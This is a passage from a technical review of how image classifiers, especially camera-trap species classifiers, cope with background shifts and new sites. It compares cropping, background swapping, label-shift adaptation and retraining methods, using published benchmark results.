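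Training on balanced photographs from site A would teach a classifier to disregard the difference between grass and snow, but this may not help in a desert, because the photographs contain no information about sand. If the network's features for sand resemble those for a fox's coat, it could label every animal on sand a fox. Equal accuracy across the four training groups would not reveal this problem. Group DRO has the same limitation even for a familiar background such as snow. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) notes that Group DRO treats the images within each group as having a fixed distribution, so it does not account for changes inside a group, such as snow in deep shade at a new camera.

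Tests at new camera locations give a better idea of what to expect. DomainBed's version of the camera-trap data has four locations, and networks are trained on three and tested on the fourth. ERM originally averaged 46.1%, but scored 49.0% when *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeated the experiment. The same study retested IB-ERM, a variant of ERM that limits the information in the features. Its score fell from the published 56.4% to 50.3%, only 1.3 points above ERM, which is less than the 2.9-point difference between the two ERM results.

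Some papers report larger gains. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) gives 53.7% for its own method on these cameras, compared with 47.8% for ERM and 52.9% for the best earlier method. But new methods can also lower scores. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) used 384 training runs to test one, and it scored about 3 points below ERM on the camera traps. It also scored lower on the other three datasets, although the overall difference was not statistically significant.

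Better pretraining may account for part of the progress credited to training methods. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, divided DomainBed's test images by how well the pretrained network already matched them with their labels. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method tested struggled on the rest.

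## Does cropping, removing or replacing the background help?

Developers can change the images instead of the training method, either by cropping or removing the background or by showing each object on many backgrounds. In the most direct test on camera traps, cropping around the animal cut the loss of accuracy at a new location by about half, and removing the rest of the background didn't improve accuracy further overall. Replacing backgrounds during training helps most when they are very strongly linked to the labels in the training data.

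### What each operation leaves behind

Cropping to a box around the object leaves some background inside the box. A box around a deer on snow still contains the snow between its legs, and a square crop of a long animal contains even more background. A crop can also be too tight. *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026) found that moderate context helped in identifying marine species. Very tight crops lost useful surroundings, while loose ones risked including background patterns and neighbouring organisms.

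A mask deletes every pixel outside the object's outline, but the outline can still give a clue about the background. For example, the outline of a deer in tall grass is missing the legs. The remaining pixels also show whether the image was taken in infrared or daylight.

A swap puts the cut-out object on a different background. This can break the link between label and background, but it adds rough edges, mismatched lighting and animals standing in impossible places. In the ImageNet-9 experiments described earlier, training on pasted images lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 11 points, even when each new background came from an image of the same class.

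### Crops and masks at a new camera location

In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, Vyskočil and Picek (2024) trained three classifiers on Beery and colleagues' American camera-trap dataset, using whole images, square crops around the animals that MegaDetector found, and crops from which the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation program, had removed the background. Each cell gives accuracy at familiar locations, then at a new one.

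| Classifier | Whole images | Crops | Crops with background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 84.4% → 54.4% | 89.6% → 75.2% | 87.3% → 70.8% |
| BEiTv2 | 85.9% → 53.0% | 90.1% → 75.0% | 89.2% → 75.5% |
| EfficientViT | 83.5% → 60.4% | 87.2% → 76.9% | 85.5% → 74.2% |

The paper describes the losses as roughly 30% without cropping and 15% with it, meaning percentage points. The exact losses are 23 to 33 points for whole images, 10 to 15 for crops and 11 to 17 for masked animals. Relative to their accuracy at familiar locations, whole-image classifiers lost 28% to 38%, and crop classifiers 12% to 17%.

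Cropping removed 42% to 47% of the errors at the new location, but only 22% to 33% at familiar ones. In the 2018 experiment, it removed about half of the errors at both. The newer result is therefore better evidence that cropping does more than preserve detail. However, it comes from Beery and colleagues' validation images, which include only one new location. Vyskočil and Picek also chose these three classifiers for their accuracy on the same images. Two convolutional networks that they tested only on whole images lost about 50 points.

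Removing the background after cropping lowered average accuracy on all three datasets, by about 2 points in America, 3 in Central Europe and 1 in New Zealand. The paper's text gives a drop of 5.1 points for the American data, which doesn't match its table. SAM, which made the masks, began to fail on infrared images and small animals, so some masks probably cut off part of the animal. Masking lowered accuracy more when the network hadn't been trained on masked images. Vyskočil and Picek also classified images by using DINOv2, without further training, to find the most similar labelled image. On the American data, this method's accuracy was 74.4% with whole images, 83.2% with crops and 75.6% with masked animals.

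All of these methods depend on finding the animal first. Vyskočil and Picek got about 50% accuracy when they treated every image without a detection as empty, and 67% to 68% when a second classifier examined the whole image in those cases. Hockerts and colleagues warn that detectors may fail on the most difficult images, where a classifier most needs help. Still, crop-based systems are now widely used, and Fergus cites a large comparison in which cropping improved macro F1 by around 25%.

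### Training on swapped backgrounds

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) tested background swapping on iWildCam in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. They pasted training animals onto backgrounds from other training cameras and left the test images unchanged. Macro F1 on test images from new cameras rose from 30.2 without swapping to 34.7 with random backgrounds. It reached 36.5 when they used only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the pasted animal's species.

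That restriction preserves some information about habitat. An elephant can appear in front of any savanna where a camera has recorded elephants, but not in a Guatemalan forest. The restriction would still weaken a link like the one at site A, because the meadow and snowfield cameras described earlier each record both species, so both animals can appear on both backgrounds.

Gao and colleagues had outlines of the animals. Automated Background Swapping (AutoBackSwap), a method from June 2026, needs only rough outlines for a few hundred images:

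1. A person divides each of these images into a 16-by-16 grid and marks the squares that contain the object. For Waterbirds, marking 287 images took a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from them to find the object in the rest of the training images.
3. The method makes two masks for each image. A strict one cuts out the object with as little background as possible, and a generous one removes every trace of the object from the background.
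4. An image-generation network fills the hole in the background.
5. The method rotates, resizes and moves the objects, combines them at random with the filled backgrounds, and trains a classifier on the results.

Its developers tested it on the usual version of Waterbirds and on a version whose training data has no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Rare groups included | Rare groups removed |
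|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

The second column shows the main advantage of swapping, which is that, unlike reweighting, it can create images for a group that has none. An earlier background-editing method, which had the exact outline of every bird, reached 79.1% in that setting. The quality of the filling mattered little, since using the background's average colour lowered the score by only about 2 points. Masks that missed the edges of the bird lowered it much more, perhaps because they left parts of the bird in the supposed background.

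Waterbirds is a favourable test for this method because its test images are also birds pasted onto scenes. Training on pasted birds therefore makes the training images more like the test images. The other two datasets, Spawrious and a set of vehicle pictures, came from image generators. On Spawrious, AutoBackSwap had higher worst-group accuracy than both ERM and group DRO in five of six tasks. None of these tests involved a new camera or hospital.

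The developers also tested large pretrained models without training them on the task. On Waterbirds, CLIP and SAM3, a newer version of SAM that finds objects from a text prompt, scored below even ERM. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, did better, but only when the prompt told it to ignore the background. On Spawrious, CLIP had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method in three of the six tasks. The developers suggest this is because dogs are common in CLIP's pretraining data and Spawrious pairs breeds with backgrounds that have no strong link to them in ordinary photographs.

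### Generating new backgrounds

Swapping can only reuse backgrounds from the training data. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, used an image generator to create four new backgrounds for each object from text prompts, such as a misty lake or a forest floor. They then trained a network to produce similar features for pictures of the same object on different backgrounds, and finished with group DRO.

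Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, compared with 92.3% for last-layer retraining. On foxes and wolves from NICO++, it was 87.4%, compared with 87.3%. Both differences are well within the variation between training runs. The gain was clearer on cats and dogs from MetaShift, at 81.7% compared with 72.8%, although another method reached 78.3%. The MetaShift and NICO++ results are useful because the test photographs show settings absent from training, but the two test sets have only 460 and 649 images.

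Training with the generated images but without the step that matches features across backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6% on Waterbirds, below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for ordinary group DRO.

### Destroying the object to expose the background

Another approach damages the object and keeps the background. *Nuisances via Negativa* uses altered images to discover which training images follow a misleading link:

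1. Alter each image so that the object is unrecognisable, for example by shuffling small patches or covering the centre.
2. Train a first model to predict the label from the altered images. If it beats guessing, it must be using something other than the object.
3. Train the final classifier on the original images, using the first model's predictions to set the weights.

If $T(x)$ is the altered image, the weight is

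$$w = \frac{p(y)}{p(y|T(x))}.$$

This is the balancing weight from the previous section with $T(x)$ in place of the recorded background $z$. At site A, shuffled patches would still show grass or snow, so the weights would be the same without anyone labelling the ground. The alteration has to make the animal unrecognisable to the first model. If that model could still recognise deer by their coats, the weights would also weaken the link between coat and species, which the final classifier needs.

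The paper tested this with NuRD on Waterbirds and on chest X-rays from two hospitals, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. In both datasets, 90% of training images followed the misleading link, and the link was reversed in the test images.

| Source of the weights | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Covered centre | 86.9% | 78.7% |
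| Recorded background or hospital | 87.2% | 81.7% |

On Waterbirds, the altered images worked about as well as background labels. On the X-rays, covering the centre left only a border 14 pixels wide, yet these images provided 82% of the improvement that came from knowing the hospital. The method still needed some information about the nuisance, because the researchers chose its settings using a validation set without the misleading link.

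### Keeping context that helps

Many of these methods treat the background as something to ignore, but it can identify an animal that is blurred or hidden. Gao and colleagues examine this trade-off in a linear model. Some of its background features, such as habitat, help at every camera, while others, such as the number of trees, are incidental. With $D$ training cameras and $d$ background features in total, they prove that the expected extra error at new cameras is

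$$\text{no swapping: } \ge C\left(1 - \frac{D}{d}\right), \qquad \text{all background features randomized: } C,$$

where $C$ depends on how much habitat matters. The first bound applies when $D < d$. Adding cameras does not reduce the second error, because the model never learns to use habitat. Randomizing only the incidental features avoids both problems if there are enough cameras. The proof assumes unlimited images per camera. With fewer images, randomizing everything can still help, as it did on iWildCam.

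Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, try to keep the benefit of context by classifying the whole image and the object separately. A detector proposes boxes and gives each a score $w$ for how likely it is to contain an object. The classifier has confidence $p$ in its answer for each crop, and the method selects the crop with the highest $wp$. It uses that crop's answer if

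$$w_{\text{crop}}\, p_{\text{crop}} > w_{\text{max}}\, p_{\text{whole}},$$

where $w_{\text{max}}$ is the highest score of any box, and otherwise uses the answer for the whole image. The table shows accuracy for one type of network, ConvNeXt. For the last two rows, the researchers trained one version on whole images and another on crops.

| Test images | Whole image | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
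| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| CounterAnimal, unusual backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Fungi | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Spawrious | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

Cropping lowered accuracy on fungi, perhaps because species grow in particular surroundings, although the detector also located fungi less precisely. Cropping did more harm to SigLIP2, a model trained on images and captions, whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.1% to 77.2%. Combining the two answers raised accuracy to 82.4%. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains from combining may come from averaging out errors.

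Cropping can help even without finding the object. Cropping the centre of every image, with no detector, raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 76.7% on CounterAnimal's unusual backgrounds and 37.5% on ObjectNet, so enlarging the middle of the picture may explain much of the improvement on these datasets. As discussed earlier, some of the accuracy gap between typical and unusual backgrounds in CounterAnimal also remains after the background is removed.

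The two-site example shows why combining the crop with the whole image can fail. With one box, the rule picks whichever answer has higher confidence. Suppose the animal's features are right in 80% of images. When the animal and the ground suggest different species, the whole-image classifier for site A is only 69% confident in the ground's species, so the rule picks the animal's and scores 80% at both sites. But in blurred images where the animal's features are right only 61% of the time, the whole-image classifier is 85% confident in the ground's species when the two conflict. The rule then picks that species, which is usually right at site A and usually wrong at site B. Confidence reflects how strong a clue was in the training data, not whether it still holds. The Spawrious result is consistent with this, since adding the whole image lowered the score by 11 points compared with using the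 crop alone.

### Tasks without a separate background

In scene recognition, the background often helps define the label, as noted for GeoNet, so removing it would also remove useful evidence. The same is true of many land-use labels in satellite images.

Stain and scanner effects appear on the object as well as its background, so removing the background around a tumour or lung would leave them in place, as the earlier test on tiny central patches of chest X-rays suggests. For stained tissue, Gao and colleagues instead varied the stain colours at random during training. This gave 90.5% accuracy at the unseen Camelyon17 hospital, compared with 75.3% for the best other method they tested. With CLIP as the starting model, varying the colours raised accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%.

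## How can a model be adapted to a new site or season?

Once developers have images from a new site, they can adjust a model to that site instead of training it to ignore every background. Unlabelled images can be enough if only the links between labels and backgrounds have changed. With labelled images, developers can retrain the model, but in the largest test on camera traps, simply retraining a model on a camera's past images made it much worse at recognising animals in later images.

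### Correcting the pairing without labels

Invariant training discards the ground as a clue. At site B this wastes useful evidence, because 90% of the animals on grass are foxes and 90% of those on snow are deer. Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation, the correction method that Sun and colleagues propose, learns the new links from unlabelled images without retraining the network:

1. On source data with recorded backgrounds, train a classifier to predict the label and background together, which gives $p_s(y, z|x)$.
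2. Calibrate its probabilities, so that about 70% of the images to which it gives a 70% probability of "deer on grass" do show a deer on grass.
3. Estimate how common each pair is in the target, $p_t(y, z)$, from unlabelled target images.
4. Rescale the classifier's probabilities, then add them up over the backgrounds to get a probability for each label.

The rescaling formula is

$$p_t(y, z | x) \propto p_s(y, z | x)\, \frac{p_t(y, z)}{p_s(y, z)}.$$

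Dividing by $p_s(y, z)$ and multiplying by $p_t(y, z)$ replaces the source's links between labels and backgrounds with the target's. By Bayes' rule, the result is correct if $p(x|y, z)$ is the same in both datasets.

The third step uses expectation-maximization (EM), with the source frequencies as the first estimate of $p_t(y, z)$. Each iteration rescales the probabilities for every target image using the current estimate, then averages them over the images to get the next estimate.

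In the 500 grass images from site B, for example, the ground is visible, so the only unknown is the share of deer, $q$. The animal's features point to "deer" in 26% of these images. As in the earlier calculation of the match rate, $0.26 = 0.8q + 0.2(1 - q)$, so $q$ is 10%, the true share.

EM reaches the same answer gradually. It starts from site A's share of 90%. With that share, a deer-like animal on grass has a 97% probability of being a deer, and a fox-like one has a 69% probability. Weighting these probabilities by the 26% of animals that are deer-like and the 74% that are fox-like gives a new estimate of 77%. The next four rounds give 57%, 41%, 30% and 23%, and the estimate continues towards 10%. The 77% equals the classifier's mean confidence at site B, calculated earlier, so using mean confidence to estimate accuracy is the same as stopping EM after one round.

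With the correct share, the adapted classifier always predicts fox on grass and deer on snow. The table compares its accuracy with that of the other two classifiers at different match rates.

| Match rate of the target | Best classifier for site A | Animal only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (site A) | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
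| 10% (site B) | 10% | 80% | 90% |

A rough estimate from a small sample can be enough here. Among 64 images from site B, about 32 would show grass, and the estimated share of deer would have a margin of error of about 25 points. But for any estimate between 20% and 80%, the classifier predicts the label that the animal's features indicate and still scores 80%.

The adapted classifier has higher average accuracy but does worse on the rare groups. It gets every deer on grass at site B wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Worst-group accuracy can also fall on real data. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and the nuisance attribute is their sex, it fell from 84.7% before adaptation to 51.3% after.

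### Tests on digits, X-rays and birds

Sun and colleagues first tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The classifier had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 95% of the training images, and the researchers varied this share from 0% to 100% across 21 test distributions. ERM's AUC fell steadily as the test data moved away from the training data, while the invariant classifiers' AUC stayed about the same. The adapted classifier matched the invariant ones when colour and label were unrelated, and did better when colour and label were linked in either direction. Estimating the frequencies from 512 images worked better than estimating them from 64.

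The results were similar on CheXpert chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the nuisance attribute was the patient's sex. Leaving out the calibration step lowered the AUC and made the results more variable. It also opened a large gap between the adapted classifier and one that used the true frequencies, so calibration seems to matter mainly for estimating $p_t(y, z)$. The researchers acknowledge that using a patient's sex in this way is not allowed in some applications.

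On Waterbirds, where birds and backgrounds are paired differently in the training and test images, the adapted classifier had an average accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for empirical risk minimization (ERM) and 93.5% for group-balanced subsampling. On CelebA, where the pairing of labels and attributes hardly changes, the adapted classifier scored 95.6% and ERM 95.9%.

Recording the background of every training image may also be unnecessary. When the researchers replaced the background labels of 94% of the Waterbirds training images with a classifier's guesses, average accuracy was still 95.1%. However, the validation images kept their background labels. The same procedure also reduced worst-group accuracy on a dataset of online comments from 79% to 67%.

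### When the images themselves change

All these tests keep $p(x|y, z)$ the same or nearly the same. Suppose instead that site B's images are blurrier, and the animal's features are right only 70% of the time. The features would point to "deer" in 34% of the grass images, and a method still using 80% would estimate a deer share of 23% instead of 10%. The classifier would then follow the animal's features in every image and score 70%, when it could have scored 90%.

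A background missing from the training data causes a more basic problem. If site B also has animals on sand, the classifier has no group for them and must treat each image as grass or snow. The estimated frequencies then reflect both real changes in how often animals and backgrounds appear together and the way the classifier handles sand. At a new camera, developers would therefore have to define $z$ broadly, for example as grass or snow, and hope that the remaining details don't matter. A finer description makes that assumption more plausible, but the number of groups grows quickly. Fifty species and 100 scenes make 5,000 groups, many of them with no training images.

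### Preparing for several possible targets

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, do not try to estimate the new pairing exactly. Their method trains a classifier to cope with a range of possible targets:

1. Train one network on all the source data, then use its features to fit a separate simple classifier to each source.
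2. Give each target image a provisional label by taking a weighted average of these classifiers' probabilities.
3. Train a final classifier on the provisional labels, while repeatedly searching for the weights and small changes to the image's features that increase its loss most.

If $\phi(x)$ is the network's features and $p_k$ is the classifier for source $k$, the objective is approximately

$$\min_\theta \max_\beta \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|u - \phi(x_i)\| \le \epsilon_1} \ell\Big(f_\theta(u),\; \sum_k \beta_k\, p_k(\cdot | x_i)\Big).$$

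The weights $\beta$ must stay within a distance $\epsilon_2$ of equal weights. A larger $\epsilon_2$ allows for more uncertainty about which source the target resembles, and a larger $\epsilon_1$ guards against relying too heavily on a small sample of target images.

The experiments on spurious correlations used three groups as the source and the fourth as the target. On Waterbirds, the target was waterbirds on land, with only 56 unlabelled images for adaptation. The table shows accuracy on the target group.

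| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, source data only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Group DRO, source data only | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Robust method, tuned with labelled target images | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Robust method, tuned without them | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are large, but the test is unusual because every image in the target has the same label. A classifier that called every bird a waterbird would score 100% on the Waterbirds target. The results don't show whether the method makes the classifier better at recognising birds or just more likely to answer "waterbird". Measuring accuracy on landbirds with the same backgrounds would help to distinguish these two explanations.

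Kim and colleagues drew ten random subsets from a single source and treated each as a separate source. None of the experiments used several real sources. Random subsets may be too alike to prepare a classifier for a reversed link. At site A, subsets of 200 images would mostly have match rates between 86% and 94%, and no average of classifiers trained on them would reflect site B's 10%. This may partly explain the low score on Colored MNIST. Data from sites with truly different match rates would be a better test.

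### Retraining on a camera's past images

A wildlife camera may stay at a new site for months or years while people label its earlier images. Jeon and colleagues built the StreamTrap benchmark to test whether those labels help a model classify later images. It covers the 546 cameras mentioned earlier, which come from 17 datasets in LILA BC, a public repository of wildlife images. Each camera has more than 1,000 images spanning at least six months.

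The researchers divided each camera's images into intervals of about 30 days, merging intervals that had too few images. After each interval, a model could train on all the labelled images so far, and the researchers tested it on the next interval. They kept the images in time order because a random split would let the model train on images from the same weeks as the test. To compute the score, they averaged accuracy over species within each interval, then averaged the results over intervals.

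To measure how much species frequencies change over time, the researchers used

$$\text{TCDS} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \sum_y |p_j(y) - p_{j+1}(y)|,$$

where $p_j(y)$ is the share of images in interval $j$ that show species $y$. If a camera records 80% deer and 20% foxes in one month and equal numbers in the next, that step contributes $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$. The maximum is 2, when consecutive intervals have no species in common. Two example cameras had values of 0.12 and 0.77, and many others had high values.

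This measure does not capture changes in the background. It would be zero if snow arrived but each species stayed as common as before, or if the model moved from site A to site B.

BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3% accuracy across all 546 cameras without being trained on images from any of them. For the retraining experiments, Jeon and colleagues chose 20 cameras on which its accuracy ranged from 56% to 98%.

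| Model | Average accuracy at 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without retraining | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on past images | 53.2% |
| Recommended retraining on past images | 82.2% |
| Recommended retraining on images from all periods | 90.4% |

Ordinary retraining lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras, and at one camera accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. The last row shows a method that is useful only for reference, because the model trains on images from the same periods as the test.

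Changes over time only partly explain why retraining can make a model worse. Even after ordinary retraining on images from all periods, the model did worse than the original BioCLIP 2 at 214 of the 546 cameras. Another cause is that a few species dominate the images. At a typical camera, the two most common species supply about 71% of the images, while the two rarest have only about 49 images between them. Retraining on such data can make a model lose its ability to recognise species it could identify before.

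### A safer way to retrain

The recommended recipe combines two changes. The first limits how far the network can move from its original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary retraining adjusts a million numbers. These experiments used a rank of 8, so $B$ and $A$ together contain 16,000.

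The second change is a loss called Balanced Softmax, which corrects for unequal numbers of images:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{n_y\, e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_c n_c\, e^{s_c(x)}}$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is the network's score for species $c$, and $n_c$ is the number of training images of that species. If a camera has 900 training images of deer and 100 of foxes, equal scores already give deer a probability of 90% during training, so the network need not learn to score deer higher just because they are more common. At test time the counts are removed, so equal scores give the two species equal probabilities.

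On 20 cameras chosen for this comparison, with training images from all periods, ordinary retraining averaged 85.9%. The balanced loss alone gave 85.1% and LoRA alone 86.0%, but together they gave 90.3%. The combination beat the original BioCLIP 2 at 474 of the 546 cameras. At the six cameras where it did worst, the training and test images differed sharply, for example with mostly daytime images in training and mostly night images in testing.

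When the model could train only on past images, the recipe helped more at cameras where BioCLIP 2 had been less accurate. At the ten cameras where accuracy had been lowest, the recipe raised the average from 65.8% to 78.5%. At the ten where it had been highest, the average stayed at 85.9%, and accuracy fell at four of them.

Two assumptions in the main tests also affect the comparison. The researchers gave each model a list of the species expected at its camera and left out species with fewer than ten images in an interval. They relaxed these assumptions separately at ten other cameras.

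| Model | Known species list | All 1,096 classes possible | Known list, rare species included |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without retraining | 82.5% | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| Recommended retraining on past images | 83.7% | 76.7% | 73.4% |
| Recommended retraining on all periods | 88.3% | 86.1% | 66.8% |

Retraining helps far more when no species list is available, because it teaches the model which animals to expect. When the test included rare species, retraining did not help overall, and training on all periods made the result worse. This is a serious limitation for conservation, where rare species may matter most.

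### Choosing settings and deciding when to retrain

Jeon and colleagues also tried three adjustments to the retrained models:

- They raised the scores of species that were rare or absent in the recent training images.
- They averaged the retrained weights with BioCLIP 2's original weights.
- They chose among all the earlier versions of the model, since next winter may look more like last winter than like autumn.

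At 50 other cameras, the recipe alone averaged 79.8% accuracy. Raising the scores gave 83.7%, averaging the weights 83.2%, and choosing among earlier versions 86.1%. Training on all periods gave 87.0%, so these adjustments seem to recover much of the accuracy lost to changes over time. But the researchers picked the best settings or versions using labels from the test intervals, which an ecologist would not have. Picking the best of many versions on the test data also raises the score partly by chance. The figures therefore show how much a good selection rule might gain rather than how much anyone can gain now.

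Deciding when to retrain is also difficult. For eight cameras that ran for more than a year, the researchers stopped retraining at different points and tested the model on the later intervals. The model scored 73.1% when retraining stopped after the first quarter of the intervals and 82.7% when it stopped after three quarters. BioCLIP 2 scored 76.2% without retraining. These figures come from different test intervals, so the comparison is rough, but a few months of labels may not be enough.

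The researchers also tested whether unlabelled images could be used to predict when the next update would help. They selected equal numbers of cases in which updating the model raised and lowered accuracy on the following interval. One rule was to update when the model's confidence was low, and another was to update when the new images' features were far from those of earlier labelled images. Both rules gave the right choice only 47% to 48% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

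| Decision | Average accuracy when updating helps | Average accuracy when updating hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Always update | 89.6% | 65.3% |
| Never update | 64.6% | 86.2% |

A wrong decision in either direction therefore lost more than 20 points. Confidence was also only moderately related to BioCLIP 2's accuracy at a camera before any retraining. Labelling a small sample from each new interval would show whether the current model still works, but only after that interval has begun.

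### Adapting a model to a region

An ecologist with many cameras may prefer one model for a whole region. In October 2026, Fergus described how to build one for British wildlife from DeepFaune, an openly available classifier for European animals. DeepFaune had no separate labels for some species that matter in Britain, such as red and grey squirrels. Fergus replaced its last layer with one for 28 British classes, trained that layer, then also retrained the last four of the network's 24 main blocks. The training data were 42,719 images cropped around animals.

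The test images came from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project. Initially, 1,039 of them were exact copies of images in the training archive, so Fergus removed every sequence that contained one. This left the 20,212 images mentioned earlier. Some may still have come from cameras represented in the training data. A stricter test used 1,850 images from 26 contributors with no copied images.

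The table gives accuracy both when a model had to name the exact species and when DeepFaune's broader labels, such as "squirrel", also counted as correct.

| Model | Exact species, all test images | Broader labels, all test images | Broader labels, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| British model built on DeepFaune v1.4 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
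| British model built on DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Fine-tuning mainly taught the model to use the labels that British ecologists need. It did not clearly improve its recognition of animals for which DeepFaune already had a suitable label. In the stricter test, the differences between the three DeepFaune-based models were not statistically significant.

This kind of adaptation needed little data. Starting from DeepFaune v1.4, Fergus trained models on 10% of the crops, or about 150 per class on average. When broader labels were allowed, these models averaged 88.7% on the full test set, versus 87.9% for models trained on all the crops. The smaller training run took 22 minutes on one graphics processor. As in Beery and colleagues' 2018 experiment, more images from the same sites barely improved accuracy at other sites. Fergus suggests labelling images of new sites, new conditions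 and easily confused species instead, although Fergus's experiment did not vary the number of sites.

Some failures appeared only on the new images. The models built on v1.4 and v1.5.0 gave animal labels to the same number of empty frames, 30% of the total. These errors occur when MegaDetector detects an animal that isn't there, and the classifier can't correct the mistake because it has no "empty" label. The v1.4 model also misidentified 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species absent from the test set, compared with 126 for the v1.5.0 model.

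Both models distinguished red from grey squirrels almost perfectly on held-out images from the training sites. The MammalWeb test had only three images of red squirrels, all from one sequence, and both models labelled all three as grey. Three images are too few to establish an error rate, but the mistake would matter for a trap meant to catch only grey squirrels, because red squirrels are legally protected in Britain. Fergus recommends that such a device act only on high-confidence predictions, and that its users first test it on local images of the species it must avoid.
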